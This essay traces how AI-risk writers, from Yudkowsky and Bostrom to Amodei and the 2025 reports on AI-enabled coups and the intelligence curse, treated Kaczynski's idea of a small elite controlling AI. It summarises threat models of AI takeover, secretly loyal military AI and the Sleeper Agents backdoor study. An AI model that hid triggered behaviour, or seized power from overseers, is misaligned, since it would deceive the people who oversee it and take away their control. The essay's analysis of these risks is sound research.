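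In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer called coherent extrapolated volition. The encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* (2013 copy) summarises it as what people would collectively choose if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Programmers would build a first AI to study human nature and work out from it what humanity would want, instead of writing down these choices themselves. Suppose one nation wants the AI to spread its religion and another wants it to suppress religion. The AI would work out what both peoples would want if they understood the facts and each other better, rather than take orders from whichever nation built it. It would have less to act on where their wishes still conflicted.

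Yudkowsky wanted AI to pursue everybody's extrapolated wishes partly for political reasons. In his 2004 essay, he said that programmers should avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind and should not give people a motive to fight over the AI's initial instructions. Every government has a reason to build an AI that serves its builders before its rivals do, but less reason to race if the AI will pursue everybody's wishes no matter who builds it.

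That answers the question of whose wishes an AI should serve, but it depends on the builders wanting to give the power away. A tiny elite that wanted to keep control would choose different instructions. The builders would also have to decide whose minds the AI should study and how to settle conflicts between them, and either decision could favour some people over others. Yudkowsky warned readers against spending too long on the choice of goals. He thought people enjoyed arguing about it, but he considered it easier than working out how to specify any goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

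His 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* returned to the politics of AI's builders. He imagined programmers who gave an AI the goal of establishing communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system because they believed it would bring utopia. He wrote that one could blame them for trusting themselves too much, but he also saw a factual mistake. The first communists wrongly thought their system would make people happy. An AI told to make people happy could learn from such a failure, whereas one told to establish communism would keep trying to establish it.

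This describes sincere idealists well, but Kaczynski's ruthless elite would not be making such a mistake. It would want to get rid of the masses and would correctly expect its machines to do so. Better forecasting would only make the elite more effective. Even the soft-hearted liberals are a difficult case, because the people they engineered might really be happy. The objection to their rule is that nobody else has any say in it.

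Yudkowsky had some sympathy with that objection. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), part of a long public debate with Hanson, he denied wanting to create "a God to rule over us all." He pointed to evidence that people are happier steering their own lives, a much milder claim than Kaczynski's theory of the power process. He imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background like the laws of nature, and eventually vanishing. This is nearly the opposite of rule by good shepherds. But he considered himself "barred" from programming this vision into the AI because it was only his own.

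### Bostrom's classification of disasters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described control by a small group much more directly. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counted both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential risks. By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible but not an existential disaster, because humanity could recover. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent.

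He sorted these disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. In a shriek, people reach posthumanity, but in an extremely narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

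In Bostrom's classification, the same cause can lead to different classes of disaster. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, would cause a bang if someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem and it turned the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It would cause a shriek if it took over and imposed its faulty goals on a posthuman world. A repressive world government would be a crunch if it used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts and permanently stopped technological progress. It would be a shriek if it allowed posthumanity but permitted only a small part of its possible benefits.

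Bostrom discussed control by an elite under "shrieks," one of his categories of existential risk. He wrote that a small group might form a lasting world government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers." He also described a case in which the ruler and the machine are the same. Someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy makes itself more and more intelligent until nobody can resist it. If it wants to stay unique, it can stop anyone else from being copied.

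Kaczynski's elites do not fit neatly into Bostrom's scheme. A ruthless elite that exterminated everyone else would not cause a bang, because the elite would survive. If it went on to build a magnificent civilisation, the disaster might not meet Bostrom's definition of existential at all, despite billions of murders. Bostrom did mention that such an outcome would be a shriek if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. The soft-hearted elite would cause a crunch if it kept everyone, including itself, from becoming posthuman. If only its own members became posthuman, the outcome might be a shriek, depending on how much their world left out.

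Bostrom listed the disasters in each class in rough order of probability. He put the repressive regime last among the named shrieks, after the copied mind and the flawed superintelligence. But he thought shrieks as a class had "substantial probability" and deserved a place in strategic planning, so he still took elite control seriously.

Some of his remedies could make it more likely. To stop the spread of nanotechology capable of destroying the biosphere, he was willing to let a powerful nation or coalition attack an uncooperative country pre-emptively. He also recommended developing surveillance, which would help governments enforce the rules. In a note, he acknowledged that dictators could use it too, and hoped that the public would be able to monitor the surveillance agencies. For that to be a safeguard, the public would need enough power to act on what it saw, and people under Kaczynski's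 elite lack that power.

Bostrom knew Joy's essay. He cited it in a note to his section on bangs, as a controversy that had drawn attention to some of these dangers, and he thanked Joy for discussions that had helped the paper. But he cited nobody for the passage on a small group with a superintelligence, and Kaczynski's name does not appear in the paper. He may have taken the idea from Joy's quotation of Kaczynski without saying so, but it seems more likely that he reached it another way. His small group gains power through a sudden jump in machine intelligence, which would be a danger even if everyone still had a job, while Kaczynski's elite already runs the large systems and becomes dangerous because it stops needing everyone else's work.

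### Ahuja, *Superintelligence* and the wider record

Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013) did quote Kaczynski, but on dependence on machines rather than control by an elite. Ahuja, a student at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, thought that talk of distant dangers distracted people from the AI already in use. He mentioned growing dependence on machines as one of those dangers and quoted part of paragraph 173 in a footnote. He credited the quotation to Kaczynski and cited both Joy's essay and the manifesto.

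Dependence was relevant to Ahuja's subject, which was whether people could trust expert systems and digital assistants. He told the story of 5 October 1960, when a new American radar system reported a missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A deputy commander reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The story is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions, but an elite might do so by involving only its own members. Ahuja came nearest to the problem of control when he asked how users could know that an assistant served them and not a programmer's "hidden agenda." He didn't connect this question with Kaczynski or extend it to the danger of rule by a few.

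Bostrom came much closer to the argument about superfluous people in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide audience. He compared workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about two million in the early 1950s as tractors and cars replaced them. If machines could do all human work for less than a person needs to live on, he reasoned, wages would no longer support people. But people, unlike horses, can own property, and investments could make their owners enormously rich in such an economy. On this reasoning, anyone without property would depend on property owners or on a state that taxes those owners.

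Bostrom also distinguished the problem of making sure that a project's human developers carry out its sponsors' wishes from the problem of making sure that the machine does. Solving both would still leave the sponsors in charge, so he proposed a "common good principle," under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, this principle can guide well-meaning builders but can't restrain others.

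Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces the movement's ideas from their origins to its disputes with critics of technology. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable of the full range of intellectual tasks. It divides them into actions by society, external constraints on AGI systems, and safeguards built into their design.

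In the table, "unchecked" leaves a question open and doesn't mean "no."

| Work | Cites Joy? | Cites or quotes Kaczynski? | Control of AI by a few? | Credits either man for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians discussion, March 2000 | Yes | Yes, including the "tiny elite" line | Yes, Allsop and Atkins disagreed about it | Allsop credited Joy |
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
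| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) | Yes, on extinction | No | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk (2008) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Partly, through programmers who impose a political system | Unchecked |
| Ahuja, *Man and Machine* (2013) | Yes | Yes, the machine-control branch only | No | Does not arise |
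| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Yes | Unchecked |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

The table has too many open entries to establish that writers of this period generally ignored Kaczynski's scenario. Bostrom's discussions of rule by a few people with AI, in 2002 and again in 2014, count against the broader claim that they ignored that possibility altogether. His 2002 paper shows that a leading writer on AI risk could read Joy, talk to him and discuss a small group in control of AI without naming Joy or Kaczynski as a source for the idea.

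The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) and later papers that the public should control superintelligent machines through democratic government, so that the machines would serve everyone and not just the rich and powerful institutions able to build them. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession struggles and the example of freer, richer countries had weakened past totalitarian regimes. He argued that new technology and a world government could remove those weaknesses and make such a regime last.

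## Later authors who cite Joy or Kaczynski

Since 2015, writers who name Joy or Kaczynski have mostly cited them for points other than the argument about an elite. Jason Crawford and Roman Yampolskiy quoted Kaczynski on dependence on machines, and Ole Martin Moen quoted him on life under the good shepherds. Dario Amodei, who runs an AI company, quoted Joy on lone attackers and gave Kaczynski as an example of one. Amodei also wrote at length about a few people seizing power with AI, but he cited neither man there. These four authors approach the subject from very different directions, but they are too few to show what the whole field has read.

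### The passage on dependence

Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and defends industrial progress, printed part of the manifesto's passage on machines, with "AI" in place of "machines," and asked his readers to guess the author. In The Roots of Progress' *Quote quiz answer*, he named Kaczynski and gave a slightly longer version in the original wording. The longer version starts with the supposition that machines can do everything better than people and stops at the warning that turning them off "would amount to suicide." It includes the sentence in which Kaczynski introduced two cases, one of them with people still in control, but not what he expected to happen in that case.

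Crawford said he was interested in where ideas come from, not in discrediting the argument by linking it to a terrorist. He thought it worth knowing that somebody had expressed this one long before modern neural networks. An argument from 1995 can't rest on anything researchers have since learned about how AI systems behave. Its supporters may see this as a strength, because the argument never needed such evidence. A sceptic may reply that people who believed it without evidence would go on believing it whatever the evidence showed. Crawford didn't choose between these readings. His substitution would work equally well in paragraph 174. Most people who read that a tiny elite would control the large AI systems would probably think of the companies that own today's data centres.

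He had found the quotation in a 2009 essay on Kaczynski by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and he endorsed Kelly's reply to the manifesto. Kelly denied that technology robs people of freedom. He argued that billions of people have left homes much like Kaczynski's cabin for cities because cities offer them more choices. Even Kaczynski filled his cabin with boots, buckets and food that he had bought. This is good evidence about the past, and it strongly answers the manifesto's main complaint about industrial society. It is a weak answer to the forecast about the elite, because a migrant usually has more choices in a city when somebody there will pay for the migrant's work, and paragraph 174 describes a future in which nobody would pay for it.

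Like Ahuja seven years earlier, Yampolskiy (2020) quoted only the part of the manifesto about dependence in *On Controllability of AI*, ending at the same words about suicide. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a co-author of the 2014 survey of responses to AI risk, had a reason to stop before paragraph 174, which describes control by an elite. He argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. If he is right, that elite could not stay in charge for long.

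Yampolskiy illustrated the difficulty with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without an order because its software has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Each step gives the passenger some protection from careless orders but less say over the journey. Delegated control resembles how the shepherds would treat everyone, except that software rather than a person decides what is good for the passenger.

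Yampolskiy concluded that people could not have both control and safety. If machines made the decisions, people would lose control, and if people kept control, they might give contradictory or "explicitly malevolent orders." The second possibility includes Kaczynski's ruthless elite. But he defined the problem as how "humanity" can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. That definition treats humanity as a single party, so it doesn't matter which people give the orders. He also quoted an earlier writer's warning that the military might control an ultraintelligent machine and then find that "the servant can become the master."

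His argument leaves room for an elite to control its machines. He concentrated on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepted that people can fully control a simple program such as one that plays noughts and crosses. An elite might choose machines between these extremes. Machines that could farm, manufacture goods and patrol the streets would make most people's work unnecessary without being much cleverer than their owners. Stopping at that level would be difficult if a rival elite was willing to go further, but an elite without serious rivals could do it.

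Yampolskiy also argued that in any combination of a person and an AI, the human brain would become a bottleneck and eventually drop out. Kaczynski had made much the same case against merging with machines in *Anti-Tech Revolution*. Yampolskiy then cited Joy's doubt that anything human would survive if people downloaded their minds into machines. He also quoted Joy's question about whether humanity or its technologies would be master, and remarked that nearly 20 years had passed since Joy wrote that he believed there was still time to change course.

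People can come to fear dependence on machines without reading Joy or Kaczynski. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes this fear in detail and mentions neither man. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, wanted to classify every way AI could harm a whole society, and they illustrated the classes with stories. In one, managers buy software that recommends business decisions, and soon let it run their companies. Firms that keep human workers can't match the prices of those that don't, and they close. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no people.

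The companies in this web eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people rely on them for basic needs, and Kaczynski had given the same kind of dependence in paragraph 173 as the reason people wouldn't be able to turn the machines off. In the best outcome that Critch and Russell described, people manage to shut the web down and then endure decades of economic dislocation, and possibly famine. No elite keeps control of the machines in this story, though Kaczynski had thought one might. The companies' board members can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and they lose control along with everyone else.

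Critch and Russell's history of the subject begins with two works of fiction, by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and continues through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to Bostrom and other recent authors. They cite Wiener's 1960 article on the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose, but not his 1950 book, in which he feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. The history is only two paragraphs long, so the absence of Joy and Kaczynski is weak evidence that anyone was avoiding them. But it covers the long-standing worry about what machines might do, and very little of the equally old worry over who would own them.

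Their classification also separates Kaczynski's three elites, because it sorts harms partly by what the AI's creators expected and intended. An elite that used machines to exterminate people would fall under criminal or state weaponisation, and one that let people die out as a side effect of pursuing something else would fall under wilful indifference. The soft-hearted liberals would fall under "worse than expected," if their rule counted as a harm at all, since they would sincerely expect to do good. These distinctions help more with deciding whom to blame than with preventing the situation all three elites share, in which nobody else can remove them.

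### Moen's criticism of Kaczynski's ethics

Moen is the only one of these authors to quote what Kaczynski wrote about an elite. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2019, quotes the sentences about wholesome hobbies, "treatment" for the dissatisfied and the status of domestic animals. But Moen himself mentioned the elite only in a parenthesis, writing that Kaczynski expected intelligent machines to lead either to humanity's eradication or to a future in which everyone would live like domesticated animals "(perhaps with the exception of a small elite)." His quotation then begins with "They will see to it" and omits the preceding words, which identify "they" as the soft-hearted members of the elite. Moen's readers are more likely to imagine a way of life than a group of rulers, especially since he compared that life with the drugged and contented society of Aldous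 Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

For the rest of the article, Moen treated eradication and *Brave New World* as the only two futures that Kaczynski thought possible without a return to pre-industrial life. He raised two objections that count against paragraph 174: Kaczynski gave no argument for ruling out all other futures, and the forecast is hard to reconcile with his later claim that no society can predict its own behaviour for long.

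Moen's main criticism concerns premises that Kaczynski never stated. Kaczynski listed the harms of technology and ignored its benefits, although average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen thought this was more than carelessness. In paragraph 69 of the manifesto, Kaczynski admitted that primitive people were powerless against disease, but said they could accept the risk stoically because disease is nobody's fault. He didn't extend this to people in industrial societies, because their troubles are "imposed" on them. Moen pointed out that Kaczynski worried about people depending on power stations that may fail, but not about their ancestors depending on rain that might not come, and that he complained about bureaucracies but not about oppressive tribes.

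Kaczynski conceded that the law allowed Americans to go and live in the wild, as he had done, but he argued that an opportunity loses its value if society gives it to people, because they are still "on a leash." Moen wrote that, on these terms, "industrial society simply cannot win." If technology's harms count in full, while its benefits and nature's harms hardly count, any industrial future will look worse than any wilderness. This helps explain why Kaczynski was willing to risk so much suffering on a revolution that might fail. Moen compared his position to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, who has reason to attempt an escape even if it probably won't succeed.

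This criticism of Kaczynski's case for destroying industry is persuasive, but it does less damage to his account of the elite. The difference between natural and imposed harm matters there because a ruler who controls the food supply can threaten people to make them obey, and a drought can't. The remark about the leash also makes more sense in that setting. Kaczynski exaggerated, since an American in 1995 who wanted to live in the woods had courts, voters and a constitution on his side, but people under the shepherds would have only the shepherds' permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued, without any of Kaczynski's hostility to technology, that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A reader who accepts Pettit's view can reject every premise that Moen exposed and still object to rule by a kind elite.

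Moen also thought that some of Kaczynski's worries were reasonable and that prominent supporters of human enhancement had come to share them, with Joy as an early example. Bostrom, like Kaczynski, feared that competitors in an arms race would build powerful AI before anyone knew how to handle it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human beings evolved to live in small tribes with spears and clubs, and are too short-sighted, aggressive and hostile to outsiders to be trusted with modern technology. Moen contrasted Savulescu's view with that of Kaczynski, who thought the future was unfit for people.

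Moen much preferred the remedies of Bostrom and Savulescu, who both wanted more research on existential risk, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation. Savulescu also wanted more surveillance, and he supported "moral enhancement," the use of social and perhaps biological methods to make people more cooperative and empathetic. Moen noticed that Kaczynski had considered something similar when he remarked that people might need engineering to adapt to their new lives. Moen supposed that Kaczynski rejected the idea because he thought no life altered by technology could be good. Paragraph 174 suggests another objection. Kaczynski expected surveillance and psychological engineering to strengthen the elite, and whoever ran a programme of moral enhancement would decide which traits counted as improvements. A government might well count obedience as cooperation. Moen left the elite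 out of his discussion, so he did not consider this objection.

Moen thought carefully about whether to discuss Kaczynski. He accepted that philosophers shouldn't help to make violence an effective way of spreading ideas. But Kaczynski's ideas were already well known, partly through the television series *Manhunt: Unabomber*, and Moen thought the worst situation was one in which everybody knew them and nobody criticised them carefully. David Skrbina was the only academic philosopher who had previously discussed them in any detail. He opposed the violence but had exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and called him "a revolutionary for our time." Moen also thought the ideas deserved attention on their merits. He hoped that showing exactly where an ideology goes wrong might discourage some potential terrorists more effectively than condemnation or threats, but he offered no evidence for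 this and admitted that philosophers could play only a modest part.

Moen, though a careful critic, quoted Joy's admission in a footnote that he saw "some merit in the reasoning" but, like Kaczynski's publisher, left out the words that limited it to a single passage. The omission could mislead readers about what Joy had endorsed.

### Amodei on lone attackers

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He imagined that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might appear in about 2027, with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He considered five dangers: the AI might have bad aims of its own, small groups might use it for destruction, powerful groups might use it to seize power, it might disrupt the economy, and rapid progress might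 have harmful side effects. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay to readers of *Fortune* more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei headed his section on the second danger with Joy's phrase "A surprising and terrible empowerment" and quoted Joy's essay on why the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would be within reach of individuals. In a footnote, he recalled reading the essay when it was new and said it had "a profound impact" on him. He still thought it too pessimistic and rejected relinquishing whole areas of technology, but he called the issues it raised "surprisingly prescient." Joy quoted Kaczynski's passage in full near the beginning of the essay, so Amodei had very probably read the prediction about a tiny elite a quarter of a century before he wrote about elites himself.

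Amodei developed Joy's point into a more exact argument. Killing on a vast scale requires both ability and motive, and few people have both. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 10,000 have the skill to start a plague and 1,000 would like to. If skill and malice were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. He thought the true figure might be lower, because people with that much skill tend to be disciplined and to have careers they don't want to lose. But if an AI could guide anyone through the work, all 1,000 would be dangerous.

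Amodei named Kaczynski as probably the most famous of the rare people who have had both ability and motive, and noted that he evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. He mentioned Kaczynski's "anti-technological ideology" but not what it predicted about machines. Joy had treated Kaczynski as both a source of warning and an example of what to fear, while Amodei treated him only as an example of what to fear. Kaczynski is an imperfect example for Amodei's argument, because a doctorate in mathematics doesn't teach anyone to make weapons. His patience probably mattered more. Amodei considered a version of this objection, that most disturbed people would give up on a project that took months even with an AI's help. He called it the best objection to his view, but thought it "very flimsy protection."

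### Amodei on power in the hands of a few

Amodei thought people should probably worry substantially more about powerful groups using AI to seize power than about lone attackers, which reverses Joy's priorities. He reasoned that the strongest groups are the most dangerous when it comes to seizing power, because a group has to overcome everyone else to do it. An attacker who wants to cause destruction needs only a weapon that is hard to defend against, so the greatest danger there comes from the many people who might try. He also warned that the remedies can conflict, since an overreaction to terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state."

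Amodei thought AI would make repression easier because machines, unlike soldiers and officials, would not balk at inhumane orders. He worried in particular that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He added that AI could read a whole country's messages to find disloyal citizens, and could influence people's opinions over years of daily conversation, both of which were techniques on Kaczynski's list.

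Kaczynski's other premise, that the masses would be superfluous, has a counterpart in a separate part of the essay, on the economy. Amodei wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if people lost this leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working." He said others had written about the problem but did not name them. Wiener and Bostrom had also described how machines could leave workers with nothing to sell, so Joy's essay, which he remembered, is only one of many possible sources.

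Amodei measured the concentration of wealth by the largest American fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's was worth about 2% of the country's yearly output in his time. The same share in early 2026 would have been about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei expected AI to create fortunes of several trillion dollars. He wanted governments to tax them and the rich to give much of their money away, and he warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob." This threat works only while the public has some power, which Amodei thought it might lose.

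Near the end of the essay, Amodei described a life much like the one under the shepherds. AI systems might watch people constantly and tell them what to do and say, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride in their achievements. But he imagined ordinary business incentives producing this life, without an elite directing it. He didn't share Kaczynski's belief that people without necessary work must lead purposeless lives. He thought they could find purpose in "stories and projects that they love" if society stopped linking a person's worth to economic output. Kaczynski would have called these projects wholesome hobbies. Amodei was less specific about what would protect people with satisfying projects from whoever controlled the machines.

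Amodei feared the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group. He ranked companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but he thought they could still use their products to brainwash millions of customers, so he wanted close public scrutiny of them. His company stands to gain from some of his other advice, such as denying advanced chips to China and supplying AI to democratic governments for defence and intelligence, which is a reason to examine that advice carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

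He thought it was impossible to stop the technology, because authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy agreed to give it up. He wanted a coalition of democracies to become strong enough in AI to contain the autocracies, while banning mass surveillance and propaganda by law at home. He compared these democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body. If the coalition succeeded, no outside power could force its leaders to respect those laws, so their own citizens would have to do it, at a time when the economy might no longer need the citizens' work.

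## Modern accounts of how AI could give a few people control

In the first four months of 2025, three groups of writers published detailed accounts of how AI could take power away from most people. All of them started from the point that rulers have always needed many other people's help, which FC had left unsaid in paragraph 174. They disagreed about what would happen if rulers stopped needing it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described a small group that deliberately seizes a state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) described governments and companies that stop investing in people because people no longer earn them anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a loss of power that nobody plans and that may leave no human in charge.

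### Seizing power with loyal machines

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report, begins with how people stage coups without AI. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs 50 officers to keep him in office. Each has a 95% chance of obeying, and a single refusal would ruin the plan. If the officers decide independently, he has about an 8% chance of success. If machines that always obey replace all but three of them, his chance rises to about 86%.

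Real officers tend to join whichever side seems to be winning rather than decide independently, and about half of the coups attempted since 1950 have succeeded. But plotters still have to win over or frighten many armed people, which they wouldn't need to do if they had machines that simply obeyed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought the danger could come from people who already hold office. A head of state or a general could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to him, then order them to keep him in power. Machines also do the work for FC's elite, but he didn't discuss who would do its fighting. In the report, the decisive step is replacing soldiers and officials, as it later was in Amodei's essay. This step doesn't require machines that are better than people at everything, so a president could automate the army and the tax office while most of the country still had jobs.

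The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could build military robots that pass the army's security tests and turn on the government once deployed. Some evidence suggests that developers could hide behaviour in this way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one method taught some models to conceal it better. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, as a plotter would, though inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than helping to overthrow a government.

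People without an army could gain power by keeping the best AI to themselves. If only a few senior people at a company or in a government could use systems with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, they could build up their power until they were ready for a coup. Paragraph 174 of the manifesto treats the elite as one group that already controls the large systems. In the report's account, a handful of plotters could take power from the rest of the elite as well as from the public. The people with the most to lose at first therefore include generals, ministers and rival executives, which gives the public some powerful allies.

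The report mainly covers how a few people could seize power, and it leaves open what they would then do with everyone else. If they took over while the economy still ran on human labour, they would have a selfish reason to keep people alive and working. That reason would weaken later, after the public had lost the means to remove them.

A coup of this kind depends on the machines handing power to the person who asked for it. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a successful coup would be encouraging evidence about alignment, because AI systems able to take over a country would have handed it to a human. But the same participant thought that an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.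 This is a strong objection to the idea that an elite would be secure, and Kaczynski's account of dependence raises a similar doubt about his own elite. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, who would lose power whether or not the machines obeyed the plotters. The danger might not deter the plotters either, since people who attempt coups already risk execution.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted AI companies to write and enforce rules against this sort of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. They wanted governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing the most capable systems with a legislature, the courts and a few rival companies is a sensible compromise between a monopoly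 and the open access Joy would have feared.

Buying from several suppliers makes it harder to seize an air force through its software. If one company's software runs every drone, someone could use a hidden loyalty in that software to take over the whole force. If four companies each supply a quarter, the disloyal drones will be outnumbered three to one. But using several suppliers doesn't protect against a president who lawfully commands all the drones. The machines would have to refuse if he ordered them to arrest the legislature. To do so, they would need to judge which orders are lawful, and they might refuse a lawful one by mistake. Protecting the public from the president therefore means building machines that sometimes disobey, which will worry anyone who mainly fears losing control of them.

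### Losing the incentive to look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* describes how AI could give a few people control without anyone plotting to take it. Drago and Laine argued that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people produce profits and taxes, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. AI that can do everyone's job would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

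Drago and Laine expected large companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, which they called pyramid replacement. In their example, an AI system in 2030 does any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies hire fewer graduates instead of firing anyone, because this attracts less attention and gives them time to fix the system's faults. Then a recession or a bad quarter gives them an excuse for redundancies. As the systems improve, companies replace managers too, until only the senior executives remain, and a few boards may eventually replace them as well. Companies that refuse to replace staff lose business to competitors that do. Drago and Laine expected regulation, unions, investors' doubts and the value of personal relationships to slow the process, and they thought manual work would last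 longer because robots were further behind.

This adds intermediate steps to paragraph 174, which moves directly from machines that can do all the work to masses whom nobody needs. It also shows how the elite might shrink. The managers who dismiss the graduates are the next to lose their jobs, so many people who now count as elite would become superfluous too.

Drago and Laine also explained why those left at the top might stay there. Talent is hard to buy at present, because a rich investor has to recognise a brilliant researcher, find her before anyone else does, and persuade her to give up work she may love. With AI, anyone who can pay for the computers can run as many copies of the best researcher as they like. The rich could then turn money into results much more reliably, while people who start without money would lose the usual ways of catching up, such as founding a company, making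 a discovery or writing an influential book. A century from now, a person might owe their position to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. FC gave no such reason why the elite would last, and Kaczynski later argued that no group could stay in charge for long.

The essay takes its name from the resource curse: countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. *Rentier states*, which live on income from a resource instead of taxing their people's work, have less reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggested that a government's accounts would show when AI was having the same effect. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich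 country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies and their customers rose to shares like those, the state would depend much less on everybody else.

Resource income doesn't always make rulers neglect their people. Drago and Laine quoted the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the money.

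Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on the public when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and welfare spending helped to win people over. The comparison is more worrying for AI than it first appears, because the sultan was generous partly out of fear of rebellion, and an army of obedient machines could remove that danger. If Eibl and Hertog are right, FC's soft-hearted elite is less likely than his ruthless one once nobody can rebel, unless the elite has better motives than fear.

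The resource curse is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier histories and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals had not generally made them less democratic. On this view, many oil states were autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did become an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. A state that received them could stop listening to its taxpayers. Companies that kept them would be the new rentiers, and Drago and Laine expected AI developers to try to become rentiers.

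A more common objection is that people will always want other people for some jobs. Most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine accepted this, but replied that the state would have no reason to pay for schools and parents without wages couldn't pay the teacher. This answers the claim that such jobs would protect everyone, but it is too strong as a prediction. Voters who still control a government can make it pay for schools whether or not the schools earn anything, and people with savings or shares could also pay for them.

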